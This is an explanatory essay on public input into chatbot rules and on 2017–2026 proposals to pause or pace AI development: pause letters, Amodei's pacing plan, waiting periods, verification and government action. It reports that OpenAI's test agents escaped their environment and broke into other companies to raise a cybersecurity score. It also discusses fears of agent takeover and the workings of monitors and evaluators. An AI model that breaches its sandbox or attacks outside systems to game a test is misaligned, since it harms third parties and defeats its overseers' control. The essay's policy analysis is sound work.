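AI has solved one of Feinberg's practical problems. In 1969, reading a page from each of 300 million participants would have taken thousands of clerks. If a page is about 700 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, the pages total 210 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read them all for $210,000. People might not accept its summary, however. OpenAI worried that a process with many automated parts might not seem legitimate, because people would find it harder to understand.

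Unlike Feinberg's agency, the companies also control the technology. His agency would have had to persuade other institutions to act on humanity's goals, while Anthropic could train a model on the public's rules as soon as it had them. But Feinberg was asking a far larger question, whether humanity should abolish death or merge its minds. Americans who broadly agree that a chatbot should be honest may disagree completely about either idea.

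Chatbot rules are also easy to change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and says it has changed substantially since the first version in 2024. This flexibility is an advantage over Feinberg's plan when a rule turns out badly, but it also lets the company remove a rule the public chose as easily as it added it.

### Disagreement, framing and power

Choosing only the rules that everyone supports leaves out the questions on which people most need a decision. In Anthropic's experiment, one statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither got enough agreement across the two groups to enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the accepted rules. Partial agreement may still be better than none, and people could use different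 chatbots where they disagree. OpenAI has suggested offering several sets of defaults. This works for a chatbot's manners or politics, but people cannot each have their own answer to whether a change should affect every later generation.

Organisers can also influence the answers through the questions they ask. The Anthropic experiment started with 21 sample rules, seven of them inspired by the company's own constitution. The organisers argued that the samples had little effect because participants soon added many others. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by running the process again with different samples. They also rejected a suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity, because chatbots had no way to do so at the time. AI agents that can send messages can now do this, so the public's opinion on it would be useful. In OpenAI's survey, participants judged answers containing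 erotica without being asked to weigh children's safety. More time and better information would help, as they did for the citizens' panels in Denmark, but whoever chose the information could still influence the answers.

The companies' power is harder to deal with. Both companies published their data, so outsiders can see at least some of what the public wanted and the company refused, but neither promised beforehand to do what the public said. A company could commit to adopting any change with enough support across groups unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. It would still decide which questions to ask, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the most important rules in its Spec.

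Idealising people's wishes does not remove this problem. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers switch the machine off before its final activation but not adjust the outcome: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In the Arbital page's version, the AI would also extrapolate what the project's contributors alone would want, and that result could veto humanity's. After a veto, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else. The contributors' extrapolated wishes could veto that result too.

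A commenter on the page doubted that counting every living person equally was a good way to avoid conflict, since it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to keep powerful people from fighting over the machine, they may demand a larger share. A plan that includes more of humanity requires its builders to give up more influence, and only they can decide whether to carry it out.

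## Proposals to slow or pace AI development

People need time to agree on what they want from AI and to build the necessary safeguards. Since 2017, researchers, AI companies' employees, and finally the heads of the largest laboratories have called for more caution or a slower pace. Governments have mostly responded with voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 the United States forced one company to withdraw two models for a few weeks.

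### Principles, a pause and a prohibition

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other thinkers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. Discussion groups looked for principles that nearly everyone could accept and arrived at 23. Almost 2,300 people had endorsed them when Gizmodo reported on them. According to the text reproduced by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, and AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

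The principles did not include any request to stop or wait. The biologists of 1974 had named the experiments they wanted colleagues to defer, and their moratorium held partly because few laboratories could do the work and one agency paid for most of it. The AI principles did not list any experiments to defer, and no funder backed them. They also covered transparency only briefly, as Hibbard (2017) pointed out in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. Only two of the 23 dealt with it, one about the causes of harm and the other about court decisions. He thought the public needed to know much more, because many actions of advanced AI would be too subtle for people to notice.

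The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the companies refused. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter has 31,810 signers, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers opposed it because they thought it neglected harms that AI was already causing.

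No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei later explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument gives good reason to doubt that six months of laboratory research would have achieved much, but it is a poor reason to have skipped the rest of the letter's programme. Writing rules and training auditors did not depend on having stronger models, and Congress still had no such rules to enforce in late 2026.

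In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed time limit. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signers wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the law already does for drugs. The requirement for public support is unusual, because a drug company does not have to show that the public wants its product. It is close to Feinberg's view that everybody should decide on a change that affects everybody.

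The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how public support would be measured. It also leaves developers free to approach superintelligence in small steps, and they may not know beforehand which training run will produce it. The organisers' own poll found 64 per cent of people in favour and 5 per cent content with the status quo, according to thezvi's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* on a widely read AI blog.

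### The laboratories ask to be slowed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training in response.

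A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The number of signers later passed 1,290. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

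The employees asked for the means to slow AI development without saying whether anyone should use them, so people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, took a similar position with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed its drawbacks, but they favoured preparing for it because they feared that an unprepared government might react to an AI disaster with crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

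By September, Amodei no longer thought preparation was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), dated September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He wanted laboratories to admit outside evaluators, then coordinate with one another under democratic governments, and eventually reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

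Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman also promised to let in evaluators. The two governments whose agreement mattered most were hostile. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

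### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what he wanted Congress to require and named five principles. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains each principle and describes some steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing |
|---|---|---|
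| Risk assessment | A study of the risks before each frontier training run and before use inside the company, as well as before release | Assessments before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release | Holding back new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the laboratory with access like an employee's | Working with evaluators from METR, a non-profit |
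| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build later ones | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or use of models above set levels of ability without matching safeguards | Delaying its next main training run by at least six weeks |

The last principle includes the power to block training. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, but preferred that a government agency set thresholds based on what a model can do. Limits on computing power are easier to check, because chips and electricity can be counted. Thresholds based on ability would track the danger more closely and would not penalise a company that uses a lot of computing power on something harmless, but they work only if testers can tell what a model can do.

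Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they say approval could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Even a fairly good test is likely to pass a dangerous model eventually if companies keep submitting them. If a test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, its chance of catching ten out of ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

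Embedded evaluators are meant to watch a model throughout its training and check whether the company follows its own rules. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

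### What a waiting period would do

The most original part of the plan is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used to develop its successor. Amodei likens the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. It would give people time to study the model. Safety research would be exempt, and the agency could extend the wait.

The effect on speed is smaller than it sounds, since the previous model can go on helping in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did. A wait of *w* days then delays the next model by

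*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

days, provided the next model takes longer than *w* days to build. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait costs 45 days and Anthropic's own 14-day wait costs 7. If it speeds research up by only a quarter, the 90-day wait costs 18 days. The rule therefore has most effect when a model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to look at it.

A fixed waiting period would not stop progress from accelerating. If each model doubled the speed of research and every model took the same amount of work, successive models might take 180, 90, 45 and about 22 days to build without a wait, and 180, 135, 90 and 45 days with a 90-day wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, raised this objection, telling TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration. He is right if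 the period stays at 90 days. A regulator that lengthened it as models improved could do much more to prevent this, but would have to withstand companies' objections to each extension.

OpenAI published a rival proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted to limit how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as safety methods improved. To move up a level, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, starting by showing that people could see and understand what its model was doing. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits, whereas Amodei wanted Congress to make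 them law.

### What the companies did next

According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Anthropic's most powerful models so far, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

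OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and in September its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic delayed the start of its next main training run from November to January. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems and move staff to security and monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

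Outsiders cannot easily tell a delay for safety from an ordinary one. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus and gave protection against theft as the reason. Some commentators suspected that it had simply missed its schedule. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei said they would make up some of the lost time.

Some people would prefer companies to slow their releases but not their research. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI with new medicines, which laboratories develop freely but cannot sell until they have tested them. Slowing releases would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they escaped. Unlike a drug, an AI agent can act outside the laboratory before its developer releases it.

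### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company writes its industry's rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb and makers of many small, specialised models cannot. A rule costing $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but 20 per cent if it earned $100 million. Sacks's objection would be strong if Congress wrote the law loosely enough to include small firms, but Amodei's proposals target frontier laboratories, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have it tested.

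Critics who want tougher rules distrust Anthropic for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and asks why the industry should set its own pace. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the November essay but compared it with Anthropic's lobbying. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. After the draft leaked, one of the lobbyists promised to revise it. In his essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and promises to make the five principles a priority, so Anthropic's response to the next serious bill will be better evidence of its intentions than either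 the essay or the draft.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because companies usually pursue capture slowly and in private, while this argument is happening in public. But a company can argue in public while also pursuing capture in private.

Amodei's call for coordination also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and to a customer an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much the same. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to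 wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's report "AI & Antitrust" opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every laboratory to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with one another.

### What governments have done

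The Trump administration's first step was a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which gave several departments 60 days to work on the secure release of frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing system.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" describes the result as licensing in practice. The government says it has no licensing system, but it can evidently stop a release within days.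 It had published no thresholds or tests that would let companies predict its decisions, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Amodei's plan would at least put this power in a law that companies and voters could read.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, signed a one-page accord on what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his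 ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing.

Congress had passed no law on pacing by early December. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they will have 56 votes in the Senate and about 250 in the House, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a presidential veto. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, have a better chance.

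American voters seem to want slower AI development. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Wiblin cites another poll with figures of 67 and 2 per cent. Neither question mentions a downside to slowing down. A finding that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development is better evidence because it includes a tradeoff, though a vague one. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voters' revolt in November, so a politician who ignores these polls may still stay in office.

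Other governments have relied more on declarations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

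In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, much as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year"). A week later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

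### Is slowing down worth the cost?

Supporters of a slowdown argue that losing control of AI could be irreversible, and that companies are not ready to prevent it. Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His opponents reply that delay also harms people. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

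About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, then by a rough calculation, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 6 million in 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.4 points. Someone who thinks the risk is around 10 per cent, and that research can reduce it substantially, should readily accept the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 should reject it, because even eliminating that risk would be a smaller reduction than either threshold requires.

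The case for delay is weaker if rivals carry on. In the earlier example of a 90-day wait, a competitor that started level and ignored the rule would be almost four months ahead after three more models. Amodei has written that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China while the United States slows down, and he backs three bills to tighten export controls. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that lawmakers were trying to add these bills to a defence bill. Restricting chips may preserve the American lead, but it also supports the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a way to keep China behind, which makes the global agreement Amodei wants harder to reach.

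Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he fears authoritarian states would not stop, values AI's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Sanders answers that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The two might disagree less if every country could be made to stop together, since Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would then disappear. Amodei hasn't said whether he would support a pause in that case, though the blogger thezvi would like him to.

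Opponents also fear giving anyone the power to enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but never discusses how to make the officials who could shut it down trustworthy. Having no enforcer concentrates power as well. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. If laboratories keep building such models without selling them, a few thousand people will have abilities nobody else has, and no official will be able to stop them.

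### How anyone could check

Rivals can slow down together only if each knows whether the others are complying. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to find the large data centres, count their chips and learn what the chips were doing. The first two tasks are feasible, because a big data centre uses as much electricity as a city and only a few companies make the best chips. One of the bills that Amodei supports would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder, because a chip training a forbidden model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions.

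Checking the waiting period would be even harder. A company could break that rule by letting its researchers use the new model a few weeks early, which wouldn't require a large training run. Only someone who could read internal records and talk to staff would be likely to notice. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They have begun work at Anthropic, but no law gives them a right to stay. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic removed from METR's published findings most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

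There are even fewer arrangements between countries. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country is likely to let the other's evaluators work in its laboratories, so an agreement would need devices or methods that show what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. Fist and colleagues recommend that Washington act now to speed up the development of this technology. The July letter had called for much the same, and some of its signers had jobs in which they could have started building the technology themselves.
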